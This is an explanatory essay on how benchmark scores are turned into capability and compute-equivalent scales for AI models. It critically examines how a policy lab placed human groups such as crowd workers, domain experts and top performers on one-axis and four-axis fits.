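The compute factor of 150 assumes a fixed training recipe. Because recipes improve, it doesn't mean that OpenAI used 150 times as much compute for GPT-5 as Anthropic used for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ho and colleagues estimate that b rises by about 0.30 units a year among the best models, so the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The uncertainty is large, with possible values across the three Llama families running from no improvement to a factor of 50.

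By these figures, the frontier takes about eleven months to rise by 0.5 units. In that time, better recipes contribute roughly 0.27 units, so compute has to contribute only 0.23, which requires 4 times as much compute. If the recipe stayed the same, a developer would need 20 times as much compute to gain the full 0.5 units.

Training recipes also differ between companies at the same moment, so the compute needed for a given capability does too. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well, with roughly a fifth of the training compute. They also looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute, and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year. They consider this direct method less reliable than the one based on k.

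### Bigger models, more data and longer answers

Training compute grows when a model is bigger or trains on more text. Ruan and colleagues list 2 trillion training tokens for every Llama 2 model, so these models differ in compute only because they differ in size. The k of 0.20 for that family therefore reflects the gain from training a bigger model on the same amount of text. A developer who increased both might get a different gain.

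Sloth, a scaling law that Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues proposed in 2024, treats model size and training tokens as separate inputs. It keeps the idea of a few shared skills and lets model families differ in how efficiently they acquire them. With two inputs, a capability gap no longer corresponds to a single multiple of training compute, because the multiple depends on how the developer divides the extra compute between model size and data.

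The formula also uses the same k at every level of capability. Ho and colleagues point out that a new algorithm might raise k instead of b, which would save more compute in a large training run than in a small one. They had too little data to test this. If k were 0.20 low on the scale and 0.12 higher up, the same 0.5-unit gain would require 12 times as much compute at the bottom and 65 times as much at the top. Two human ranges of equal width in capability units could then have very different widths in compute if one lay higher on the scale.

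Finally, the formula counts only the compute used in the final training run. A reasoning model usually scores higher when it can work on a problem for longer, but its training compute stays the same, so the formula attributes the gain to a better recipe. The count also omits the compute used to generate artificial training text and, in distillation, to train the larger model whose outputs a smaller one learns from. Ho and colleagues excluded known distilled models from their main analysis, but developers often don't disclose distillation, and the researchers think that even OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

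### Does the main component measure size or capability?

A component that explains most of the variation among models could just reflect their size. Kearns (2025) makes this argument in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using 4,395 open models and 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark made up mostly of reasoning puzzles. The first principal component accounted for at least 73% of the variation, and Kearns regards it as a proxy for size. A second objection is that principal component analysis has no separate term for the quirks of each test. If a model loses points because of how one benchmark words its instructions, the analysis treats the lost points as a difference in capability.

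The data only partly support the first objection. Factor analysis, a related method that does allow for test-specific errors, also produced one dominant factor, but size explained less than half of its variation (R² = 0.47). The average correlation between two groups of questions was 0.64 and fell only to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size. Something besides the number of parameters therefore makes models good or bad at many tasks at once.

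Training data probably explains part of this, because Kearns measures model size in parameters, not compute. The original Llama 7B and Llama 3-8B are nearly the same size, but they score 36% and 66% on MMLU. Llama 3-8B was trained on 15 times as many tokens, using about 18 times as much compute.

Kearns' alternative, the structured capabilities model, converts scores to logits with an allowance for guessing, includes model size as a cause of each capability, and gives every test its own error term. It produces two large factors instead of one dominant one, and these explain 41% and 36% of the shared variation. A version without model size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%, so the conversion to logits is enough to split the dominant factor. This suggests that a component calculated from raw percentages may look more general than it is.

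Kearns then compared the two approaches by hiding one group of questions at a time and predicting how the best-performing fifth of the models would score on it from the rest. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for model size alone. The difference between the first two is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and most of it comes from one group of questions about the order of events. Without that group, the errors are 0.89 and 0.99. The experiment gives little reason to replace Ruan and colleagues' method, but it confirms that benchmark scores predict other benchmark scores much better than model size does.

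Other researchers have begun to combine scaling laws with educational testing. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes using measurement theory to make scaling estimates more efficient and more general.

A component that follows model size is useful for converting capability into compute. It is more of a problem once the scale includes people, because they have no equivalent of model size. The skills that improve most as models grow may not be the ones that separate human experts from novices.

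### The compute equivalent of a human score

People have no training compute in the sense used here. For example, nobody has a count of operations for a medical degree to put into the formula. But we can place a group of people on the capability scale and ask how much compute a model with the same capability would need. Ruan and colleagues ask the same question about Phi-2 and GPT-4.

The component-based procedure is hard to apply to people because it requires a score on every benchmark, and most human groups have scores on only a few. Ho and colleagues' fit can handle missing scores.

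Suppose novices in some field have a capability of 2.0 and experts 2.5. At the average k, a model that matches the experts needs about 20 times as much training compute as one that matches the novices. This doesn't mean the experts have studied 20 times as much or that their brains have done 20 times as much work.

This ratio requires only k, because b cancels out. Converting one tier on its own also requires b, and the answer goes out of date quickly. If recipes improve as fast as Ho and colleagues estimate, the compute needed to match the experts and the compute needed to match the novices both fall by a factor of about 6 in a year, so their ratio stays at 20 as long as k doesn't change.

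Small errors in human scores become large errors in their compute equivalent. If the experts' position is estimated from one benchmark with a slope of 1, a score of 93% instead of 90% raises their capability by 0.39 units, which multiplies their compute equivalent by 10. In a group of 30 experts, changing one person's score from 0% to 100% would raise the average by about three percentage points.

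## How human groups are placed on the axis

Researchers place people on the scale by running the logistic curve backwards, from score to capability:

capability = difficulty + logit(score) / slope

In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists a score of 77% on this benchmark for crowd workers, people who do short online tasks for pay. The logit of 77% is 1.21, and dividing it by the slope gives 5.8, so the crowd workers are at 145.4 + 5.8 = 151.2, compared with 150 for GPT-5. Graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics scored 98%, which puts them at 163.9.

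| ARC-AGI score | Logit | Position in ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 145.4 |
| 77% (crowd workers) | 1.21 | 151.2 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 155.9 |
| 98% (STEM graduates) | 3.89 | 163.9 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 167.3 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 178.3 |
| 100% | none | none |

On this benchmark alone, untrained people rank above GPT-5. But on MMLU, crowd workers scored 34.5%, below the small model Llama 2-7B at 43.8%. A position calculated from several benchmarks combines conflicting results like these, so it depends heavily on which tests a group took.

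### Scores near the ceiling and at chance

Increasing an ARC-AGI score from 98% to 99.9% takes only 19 more correct puzzles in a thousand, but it raises the ECI by 14 points, or about a year of frontier AI progress. The position of a group with a perfect score depends entirely on where scores are capped. Epoch AI's cap of 99.9% would put the group at 178, and a cap of 99.99% would put it at 189.

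Both human positions are uncertain. If each result came from 100 independent answers, the 95% confidence interval for the crowd workers' 77% would run from about 67.5% to 85%, or from 149 to 154 on the scale. For the graduates' 98%, it would run from 93% to 99.8%, or from 158 to 175. Mistakes in the answer key add to the uncertainty, because a group that could solve every puzzle would still score 98% if 2% of the official answers were wrong.

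Scores at chance level are just as uninformative. On GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, people with PhD-level training in other fields scored 21.9%, less than the 25% expected from guessing. To allow for guessing, Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* rescales scores so that chance becomes zero. This turns 21.9% into (21.9 − 25)/75, or −4%, which has no logit. Raising it to Epoch AI's minimum of 0.1% gives a logit of −6.9, while the unadjusted 21.9% gives −1.3. With a slope of 1, the same answers put the group either 6.9 or 1.3 units below the benchmark's difficulty. The score is too imprecise to show which is closer, because guessing on 198 questions gives a score between 19% and 31% about 95% of the time.

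### The average score and the average member

Averaging scores distorts the position of a single tier as well as the gap between two. Suppose the crowd workers who took ARC-AGI consist of three equal groups, with capabilities of 143, 158 and 173. The groups would score 38%, 93% and nearly 100%, for an average of 77%, which matches the real result. On the curve, a score of 77% corresponds to a capability of 151, but the workers' average capability is 158. The estimate is too low because the strongest third gain only a few percentage points from being 15 ECI points above the middle third, while the weakest third lose 56 percentage points from being 15 below.

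If capabilities are spread symmetrically around the average, this error always moves a group's estimated position towards the benchmark's difficulty. The group looks weaker than its average member if its average score is above 50%, and stronger if it is below 50%. Two benchmarks can therefore place the same group differently, even if every person in it follows the curve exactly.

Majority votes make individuals look more accurate than they are. If five people are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time, and the logit of accuracy rises from 1.4 to 2.8. The human score of 95.6% on HellaSwag comes from a majority vote among five crowd workers, so a typical crowd worker probably scored lower.

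### Fitting people with the models or after them

One way to place a tier is to fit the scale to AI models alone, keep every difficulty and slope fixed, and then find the capability that best explains the tier's scores. With this method, human scores can't change the estimates for any model or benchmark. A joint fit instead adds the tiers to the table as extra rows and estimates all the unknowns together, so human scores also help determine the benchmark estimates.

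The choice makes little difference on a benchmark with dozens of model scores, but it can make a very large difference on a new benchmark that no model can do. Take the earlier case where the best model has a capability of 2.6 and scores 2%. If the slope is 1, the difficulty is 6.5. If we keep those values fixed, a group of experts who score 90% would be at 8.7.

Suppose the experts' other scores put them at 3.6. A joint fit can match all the scores by giving the new benchmark a slope of 6.1 and a difficulty of 3.2. At 0.55 units a year, models would then reach 50% in a little over a year instead of seven. The joint fit is more accurate if the experts succeed because of the same general capability that the scale measures in models. If they succeed for some other reason, the fit gives the benchmark the wrong difficulty and slope, and models that take it later will be placed wrongly too.

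### Five human tiers among the models

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used a joint fit in *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, published on 9 March 2026. It added groups of people to Ho and colleagues' data as "pseudo-models", with scores from the research literature. It sorted the groups into four tiers of individuals, plus committees, whose scores come from votes or teams. To estimate when AI reached each tier, it drew a straight line through the capabilities of the three best models at each release date.

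| Tier | Who belongs to it | Capability | Date the trend line reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Human | Crowd workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled Generalist | People with advanced education in another field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain Expert | PhD-level specialists and expert professionals | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of Domain Experts | Votes or team results of experts | 2.97 | not given |
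| Top Performer | Elite performers, or the best result on record | 4.53 | October 2027 |

Skilled Generalists are just below Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, and Domain Experts are level with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, is at 2.81, between Domain Experts and committees of Domain Experts. Top Performers are 1.99 units above Domain Experts, who are the same distance above average people.

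These numbers can't be compared directly with those in the original paper. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-5 are 0.98 units apart in Ho and colleagues' fit but about 1.27 apart in the lab's, so one of the lab's units covers a smaller difference between models. This probably explains much of why the lab's trend line rises by about 0.8 units a year instead of 0.55.

All the dates come from one line, so they add no information about people beyond their positions on the axis. If the lab kept Ho and colleagues' restriction to data from 2023 onwards, the December 2022 date also comes from extending the line back past the first model.

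The lab gives a 95% confidence interval of May 2027 to March 2028 for the Top Performer date, but the interval leaves out uncertainty about where Top Performers are on the axis. At 0.8 units a year, moving the tier by half a unit would shift the date by more than seven months. The lab calls its error bars for the tiers 95% confidence intervals, but it calculates them as Ho and colleagues do, from a 5% rise in the error of the whole fit.

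This method works badly for a tier with only a few scores. If about 1,300 scores have a typical error of 10 percentage points, their squared errors add up to about 13, and 5% of that is 0.66. The Top Performer tier has two scores, both 90%. Raising its capability without limit would bring both predictions to 100%, for a squared error of 0.01 each, which together is far below 0.66. Only the fit's penalty for large values therefore limits how high the tier can be placed.

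The main fit also leaves out eight of the 38 benchmarks: ARC-AGI, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SimpleBench, TriviaQA, VPCT and WinoGrande. Most of these test common sense or simple visual reasoning, and some of their designers looked for tasks that people find easy and AI finds hard. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab argues that a person who can solve a PhD-level chemistry problem can also answer a common-sense question, whereas AI models often succeed at the first and fail at the second. It therefore kept the benchmarks on which people and models find roughly the same things difficult, mostly technical and scientific ones. ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, replaced WinoGrande as the scale's anchor.

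This filter removes five of the Average Human tier's seven scores, including the 77% on ARC-AGI that would have put average people above GPT-5. The lab therefore limits its claim about crossing dates to skills that technical and scientific benchmarks test.

### The fit with every benchmark

When the lab kept all the benchmarks, average people ranked above both Skilled Generalists and Domain Experts. Crowd workers are unlikely to be more capable than PhD-level scientists at technical work. The order was reversed because the groups had taken different tests. Most of the crowd workers' results were high scores on common-sense benchmarks, which count as difficult because models long did badly on them. The better-educated groups had mostly taken hard scientific tests and scored lower.

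The lab then filled some of the gaps with invented scores, giving Skilled Generalists and experts 100% wherever average people had scored above 90%. Most expert groups moved back above average people, but average people still ranked higher than the lab considered plausible. It suspects missing data is the cause, since average people had no scores on the hard benchmarks in this fit. It calls for testing experts on easy benchmarks and average people on hard ones.

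The experiment shows that the ranking is sensitive to missing scores. It is weaker evidence that real scores would produce the expected order, because the invented scores already assume that experts do at least as well as everyone else. The 90% rule also adds no expert score on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions on which nine untrained people averaged 83.7%, so average people keep their credit for that benchmark and experts get none.

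Complete data might not be enough either. If a group solves every simple visual puzzle and guesses on GPQA Diamond, while a model does the reverse, no choice of one capability value for the group and one for the model can predict both results, as long as each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope. For this reason, the lab later moved to a fit with four axes of ability. Measurement invariance, the condition that a benchmark relates to capability in the same way for people and models, doesn't depend on how many scores there are.

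### Where the human scores come from

The main fit uses only 13 human scores. The lab's table of technical benchmarks also lists a score of 79.7% for average people on TriviaQA, but that is one of the eight benchmarks the lab removed.

| Tier | Benchmark | Score | What the number describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Human | MMLU | 34.5% | Crowd workers |
| Average Human | ScienceQA | 88.4% | Crowd workers who finished high school and passed qualification questions |
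| Skilled Generalist | GPQA Diamond | 21.9% | People with or pursuing a PhD in another field |
| Skilled Generalist | GSM8K | 96.8% | Graduates who passed a qualification exam |
| Skilled Generalist | MATH Level 5 | 40% | One computer-science PhD student |
| Skilled Generalist | OSWorld (computer use) | 72.4% | Computer-science students new to the software |
| Domain Expert | GPQA Diamond | 81.2% | People with or pursuing a PhD in the field |
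| Domain Expert | GPQA Diamond | 69.7% | PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI |
| Domain Expert | MMLU | 89.8% | An estimate by the benchmark's authors |
| Committee of Domain Experts | FrontierMath | 35% | Problems that at least one of eight teams solved |
| Committee of Domain Experts | PRBench Finance | 79.6% | How often experts agreed with each other |
| Top Performer | GeoBench | 90% | A top player |
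| Top Performer | MATH Level 5 | 90% | One winner of three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad |

Each tier has two to four scores. Ho and colleagues drop any AI model with three or fewer, so by that rule only the Skilled Generalists, with four, would be kept. Epoch AI currently requires four scores that fall between 10% and 90% after correction for guessing, and no tier would meet that requirement.

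Testing conditions also vary a great deal. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab points to differences in sample size, payment, time limits and access to tools. It cites a paper by Wei and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. The paper found that existing human baselines are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support comparisons between people and AI, and it recommends a checklist for future studies. The individual scores suggest that this criticism is fair.

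**Average people.** The two scores for this tier contradict each other. If ScienceQA has the slope of 1 that Ho and colleagues give their anchor, a capability of 0.55 predicts a ScienceQA score of at most 63%, far below the actual 88.4%. The low MMLU score must have pulled the estimate down. The penalty for large values may also have lowered it, since that penalty has more influence on test-takers with few scores. Sampling may explain part of the contradiction, because the ScienceQA workers had to pass qualification questions first. The estimate also depends on how the fit treats guessing on MMLU. The logit of the 34.5% MMLU score is −0.64, but it falls to −1.93 after correcting for the 25% that guessing earns.

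**GPQA Diamond** favours experts by design. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), its 198 questions are those from a larger set of 448 that both expert annotators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Experts scored 81.2% on these 198, which suggests there were exceptions, since two correct answers to every question would give 100%. On the full set, experts scored 65% and non-experts 34%, a gap of 1.28 logits, although the non-experts had unrestricted web access and spent over half an hour per question on average. On the selected questions, the gap more than doubles, to 2.73 logits.

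Nobody chose the questions by whether AI models could answer them, so the selection raises experts and lowers non-experts relative to the models. The people OpenAI recruited had no part in the selection, so their 69.7% is probably a fairer estimate of what experts can do. Using it instead of 81.2% lowers the experts by about 0.6 units if the slope is 1. Ho and colleagues keep only the highest score, and if the lab applied that rule to people, the 69.7% had no effect on the experts' position.

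**MATH.** Both scores come from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), which reports an informal test meant to give a rough idea of human performance. Six university students had an hour to solve 20 random problems, doing all calculations by hand. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and the others solved 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18. The lab used the lowest result for Skilled Generalists and one of the two highest for Top Performers. Averaging the four students without a record in competitions would have given a Skilled Generalist score of 62.5% instead of 40%, a difference of 0.9 units with a slope of 1.

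Twenty problems are also too few to measure even these individuals well. The 95% confidence interval is 19–64% for the student who solved 8, and 68–99% for the medallist. The medallist's two mistakes were arithmetic errors, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that experts could in theory score 100% with enough time.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab compares these results with models' scores on MATH Level 5, the hardest of the benchmark's five levels. But Hendrycks and colleagues drew their 20 problems from the whole test set, and the lab marks both scores "all levels" in its table. The students would probably have done worse on Level 5 problems alone, so the comparison likely makes people look stronger relative to models than they are.

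The expert score of 89.8% on MMLU is an estimate of how well specialists might do if each answered only the questions in their own subject, not a test result. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and no one is an expert in all of them. Without this estimate, the Domain Expert tier would have scores on only one benchmark, GPQA Diamond.

**PRBench Finance** is a benchmark of professional finance tasks. Its 79.6% figure measures how often experts agreed with each other when grading, not how well they did the tasks. Two graders who each make the right yes-or-no judgement 88% of the time, with independent mistakes, agree about 80% of the time, whether the work is excellent or poor. The figure therefore can't be used to place anyone on a scale of finance ability.

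**FrontierMath.** The 35% comes from a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that about 40 people in eight teams had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems, with internet access. The teams averaged 19%, and 35% is the share of problems that at least one team solved. The 35% therefore gives people roughly eight attempts at each problem, whereas OpenAI's o4-mini, which competed against them, had one attempt and scored 22%. Only about half of the participants were experts in a relevant subject, and no team had an expert in each of the four advanced subjects. Epoch AI thinks the 19% average may underestimate how a team with full expertise would score, and the combined 35% may overestimate it.

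The competition also had a larger share of research-level problems than the full benchmark, 70% instead of 40%. When Epoch AI adjusted for this, the team average rose to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. The same adjustment gave about 37% for o4-mini, which actually scored 19% on the full benchmark, so the competition problems were probably easier than others at the same level. The possible human scores from this one event range from 19% to 52%, which is a range of 1.5 units on the axis if the slope is 1.

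Comparing the human teams and o4-mini on the same 23 problems avoids the adjustment. On those problems, the average team is 0.2 logits below the model, and the eight teams combined are 0.6 logits above it. With so few problems, though, one more or one fewer correct answer would change these gaps a lot.

Epoch AI also reports errors in 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's three main tiers, and now rescales models' scores on that version so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. If the 23 competition problems had errors at the same rate, the same rescaling would raise the teams' combined score from 35% to 61%, which would place them 1.1 units higher on the axis, assuming a slope of 1. The error rate among those problems could easily be different.

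**Top performers.** The position of 4.53 depends on the medallist's 18 correct answers and a top player's score on GeoBench, the photo-location test. The lab has no human score on GSO-Bench, a test of making software run faster that it names as one of its two hardest benchmarks. Its only human score on the other, FrontierMath, is the combined result of the eight teams. The forecast that models will match top performers in October 2027 is therefore weak evidence about when they will match elite programmers or research mathematicians.

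The labels themselves are uncertain. In the data for its later four-axis fit, the lab moved the Olympiad medallist from Top Performer to Domain Expert. It moved the MMLU estimate from Domain Expert to a new tier for the best high-school students, explaining that the estimate draws on the 95th percentile of student results. It also reclassified the STEM graduates who took ARC-AGI from a committee to individual Skilled Generalists. The lab dropped the 69.7% figure for experts on GPQA Diamond and now lists the 79.6% agreement rate for both finance and law. Such changes can alter the distance between two tiers without any new test results.

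### Benchmark parity and job parity

A reader of the study objected that its claims are clearly false in one sense, because average people, skilled generalists and domain experts all still have jobs. The reader thought the tier names obscured the actual finding, that AI can do increasingly complex tasks. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab replied that it had never claimed models could replace people at these levels. The lab had also warned in the study that benchmarks leave out the ambiguity, social context and long stretches of repeated work that real jobs involve. But it defended the comparison, arguing that real experts had taken these benchmarks with limited time and done worse than leading models.

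This defence works for GPQA Diamond, where two groups of specialists answered the questions, but not for the other Domain Expert score, the MMLU estimate, because no group of experts took that test. The reader's objection also applies to the lower tiers. The crowd workers' 34.5% on MMLU is a poor guide to what they can do at work, since few jobs require answering exam questions in 57 subjects without looking anything up.

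## Fits with several axes of ability

On a single axis, whoever does better on one benchmark should do better on all of them, apart from noise. People and AI models often break this rule, which is one reason average people outranked experts when the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab kept every benchmark in its one-axis fit. The usual remedy is to give each test-taker a separate ability on each of several axes. This adds many unknowns to a fit based on few scores, so it helps to know first how many abilities are needed to explain the models' own results.

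### How many abilities AI models have

One axis describes AI models fairly well. Epoch AI compared the order in which 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones, so a coding test ranks models in much the same order as a mathematics test. Some of this agreement reflects the passage of time. Epoch AI notes that correlations are higher when a benchmark has only a few scores spread over a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

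In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham looked for variation in benchmark scores that general capability doesn't explain. He applied principal component analysis, the method Ruan and colleagues used for their scaling laws, to the data behind the ECI. The first component accounted for about half the variation and gave similar positive weights to a wide range of benchmarks. To test whether the smaller components were meaningful, Burnham compared them with components calculated from random data of the same shape, a check called parallel analysis. The second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise.

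The second component has large positive weights on The Agent Company, OSUniverse, OSWorld and the Factorio Learning Environment, which all test models on multi-step tasks in software. It has large negative weights on VideoMME (video understanding), VPCT (simple visual physics) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A colleague of Burnham's immediately recognised the pattern as Claude's. The five models with the highest values on the component were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's, so Burnham named it "Claudiness".

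Burnham estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, which often come from the same developer, so his estimates may have strengthened this pattern.

Burnham offers two explanations for why the first component dominates. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Burnham considers Claudiness a small piece of evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

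*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three abilities: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Together these accounted for 82% of the variation in the models' scores. A single score would not show that models with extra training to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50).

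The sample of 29 models was small, and the fit was poor by the usual standards of social science. A Bayesian analysis gave nearly the same three abilities, but it used the same models. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT also account for 78% of the variance in the published reasoning scores. They scored 3.11 and 3.58, while no other model scored above 1.04. The ability that Burnell and colleagues call reasoning could therefore mostly reflect whatever set these two models apart.

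*metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024) used more than 5,000 models' answers to individual questions to estimate each model's ability on six benchmarks. A single factor captured 79.3% of the variation across the six abilities. The factor's correlation with each ability, called its loading, ranged from 0.97 for WinoGrande to 0.77 for GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The squared loading is the share of variation that the factor explains. This share is 93% for WinoGrande but only 59% for GSM8K, so about two-fifths of the variation in school mathematics is separate from the general factor.

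Kipnis and colleagues fitted only one ability per benchmark because estimating more would have required many more models per question. They warn that many of the models are modified versions of others, and compare the extreme case to testing batches of clones. Five thousand related models provide much less information than five thousand unrelated ones.

*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) reports three abilities from question-level data that include four of the same benchmarks. It calls them quantitative reasoning, procedural commonsense and misconception resistance (the ability to avoid repeating popular falsehoods). This is consistent with the result from *metabench*, because distinct abilities can rise together so closely that one factor captures most of the variation.

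Kearns kept five factors in the BIG-Bench Hard data after a parallel analysis, although the last two explained very little. According to Kearns, Ilić and Gignac tried grouping benchmarks in advance by the abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but the fit was not acceptable. They got an acceptable fit with two factors, one of which was a general factor that affected every benchmark. Models may therefore not differ in the same abilities as people do.

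### Why people are harder to fit on one axis

In Burnham's contingent world, a single axis can fit AI models perfectly even though the abilities are unrelated. Suppose each generation of models gains one unit in each of two skills, puzzles and science. The first generation is at (0, 0), the second at (1, 1) and the third at (2, 2). All the models lie on a diagonal line, so one number predicts every score.

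If we add a group of people at (3, 0), they do better than the third generation of models on puzzles and worse than the second on science, so no point on the diagonal describes them. Their results reveal the second skill, which the models' scores alone could not show.

Real human scores show this pattern. Skilled Generalists score near-perfectly on ARC-AGI but below chance on GPQA Diamond. Different people took the two tests, but the graduates who solved the puzzles are unlikely to have done well on PhD-level questions outside their field.

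### A formula for several abilities

Multidimensional item response theory replaces the single capability with a profile of abilities. Each benchmark has a loading for each ability, which determines how strongly the score depends on it. With two abilities, the usual formula is

expected score = floor + (1 − floor) × S(loading 1 × ability 1 + loading 2 × ability 2 − difficulty)

S is the logistic curve, and the floor is the guessing floor. The difficulty is now the weighted sum of abilities that gives a score halfway between the floor and 100%, and the loadings replace the slope. Each additional ability adds a term to the sum.

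This example has three test-takers and three benchmarks. The puzzle benchmark has a loading of 1 on puzzle skill and 0 on science skill. The science benchmark has the reverse loadings and a guessing floor of 25%. Both have a difficulty of 1.5. The mixed benchmark has a loading of 1 on both skills and a difficulty of 3.

| Test-taker | Puzzle skill | Science skill | Puzzle benchmark | Science benchmark | Mixed benchmark | Mixed benchmark if both skills are essential |
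|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 0 | 82% | 39% | 50% | 15% |
| AI model | 0 | 3 | 18% | 86% | 50% | 15% |
| Balanced test-taker | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 62.5% | 50% | 25% |

The people's score on the science benchmark is 0.25 + 0.75 × S(0 − 1.5) = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.18 = 39%. The formula can represent a group that scores higher than another on one benchmark and lower on the other.

All three test-takers score 50% on the mixed benchmark because each one's skills add up to 3. This formula is compensatory, meaning that strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another. A non-compensatory formula, used in the last column, multiplies a separate curve for each skill. The AI model's score is then S(0 − 1.5) × S(3 − 1.5) = 0.18 × 0.82 = 15%, and the balanced test-taker scores higher than both specialists.

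Whether the compensatory or the non-compensatory version is right probably depends on the task. On a science exam, good reasoning can sometimes make up for a forgotten fact. In a long software project, an agent that writes excellent code but can't work out what the customer wants may achieve nothing. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab chose the compensatory version for practical reasons. Its non-compensatory fit did not converge, and a compromise between the two worked only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions.

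Fitting several abilities also creates a problem that a single axis doesn't have, because benchmark scores often can't determine what each axis means. Suppose we had only the puzzle benchmark and the compensatory mixed benchmark. We could replace science skill with a new ability equal to puzzle skill plus science skill. The mixed benchmark would then depend only on the new ability, and every expected score would stay the same. But the AI model, which was 3 units ahead of the people in science skill, would be level with them on the new ability.

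Adding the science benchmark rules out this substitution if loadings must be positive, as they must in the lab's fit. Science skill equals the new ability minus puzzle skill, so the science benchmark would need a negative loading on puzzle skill. Benchmarks that test only one ability are therefore especially useful, because they tie an axis to an ability we can name.

### The four-axis fit

In its one-axis study, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab said it wanted to add axes for factors such as fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. It published a fit with four axes in September 2026. The lab used the compensatory formula with a fixed guessing floor for each benchmark and the same kind of noise as the Bayesian ECI. It fitted the models together with nine human tiers: average people, Skilled Generalists, Domain Experts, a committee tier for each of these three, two groups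 of high-school students, and Top Performers. It also restored the benchmarks it had removed from the one-axis fit for being easy for people.

The nine tiers have 52 scores in total, compared with 13 in the first study's main fit. Only 6% of the table's cells are filled, a much smaller share than in Ho and colleagues' table. The fit has to estimate four abilities for each test-taker from an average of about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes.

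The lab therefore added two assumptions. One is a fixed ordering of human tiers that holds on every axis. Domain Experts must be at least as able as Skilled Generalists and as high-school students who qualified for a mathematics programme. Top Performers must be at least as able as the best high-school students, and a committee must be at least as able as its members. The lab left Top Performers and committees of Domain Experts unordered because neither is obviously better.

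The other assumption is that each release in a model family, such as Claude Opus, is likely to be better than the one before, by an amount that grows with the time between them. Strong evidence can override this assumption. The fit treats versions of a model that differ only in how long they think as separate test-takers tied to the same release.

To compare versions of the fit, the lab estimated how well each one would predict a score left out of the fitting. For each version, it added up the logarithms of the probability densities assigned to the held-out scores, so a higher total means better predictions. The table shows how much lower each version's total was than the final version's, with standard errors.

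| Fit | Shortfall in predictive score | Did the runs agree on the axes? |
|---|---|---|
| One axis | 1,000 ± 33 | Yes |
| Three axes, both assumptions | 191 ± 14 | No, ten runs against two |
| Four axes, no assumptions | 107 ± 18 | No |
| Four axes, human ordering only | 109 ± 17 | No |
| Four axes, both assumptions | 0 | Yes |

Most of the improvement over one axis comes from the extra axes themselves, because the four-axis fit without assumptions already closes about nine-tenths of the gap. This is good evidence that one number leaves out something real about ability. The size of the gap partly reflects the choice of benchmarks, since the one-axis fit in this comparison also had to cover benchmarks that people find easy.

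The human ordering didn't improve predictions, but it could still be right. The 52 human scores are too small a part of the data to change the total much, so the predictive test provides very little evidence about where the human tiers belong. The test is also easier than predicting results for a new model, because when the lab held out one score, the remaining data usually included the same model's score at another thinking setting or on a closely related benchmark.

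### Where people and models fall on the four axes

The fit produces unlabeled axes, so the lab named each one by looking at the benchmarks that depend almost entirely on it. The positions and dates below come from six of the lab's ten runs, and those six gave consistent results.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it best | Best AI models compared with people | When the trend reaches higher tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
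| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI, VPCT | Above average people, near Skilled Generalists, below experts | Domain Experts by spring 2027, Top Performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | WMDP Chemistry and Biology, science parts of GPQA, FrontierMath | Above all nine tiers | Already passed |
| Agentic Capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | Just reaching Skilled Generalists | Committees of Domain Experts by mid-2027 |
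| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, ARC (AI2), BoolQ | Below people | No forecast |

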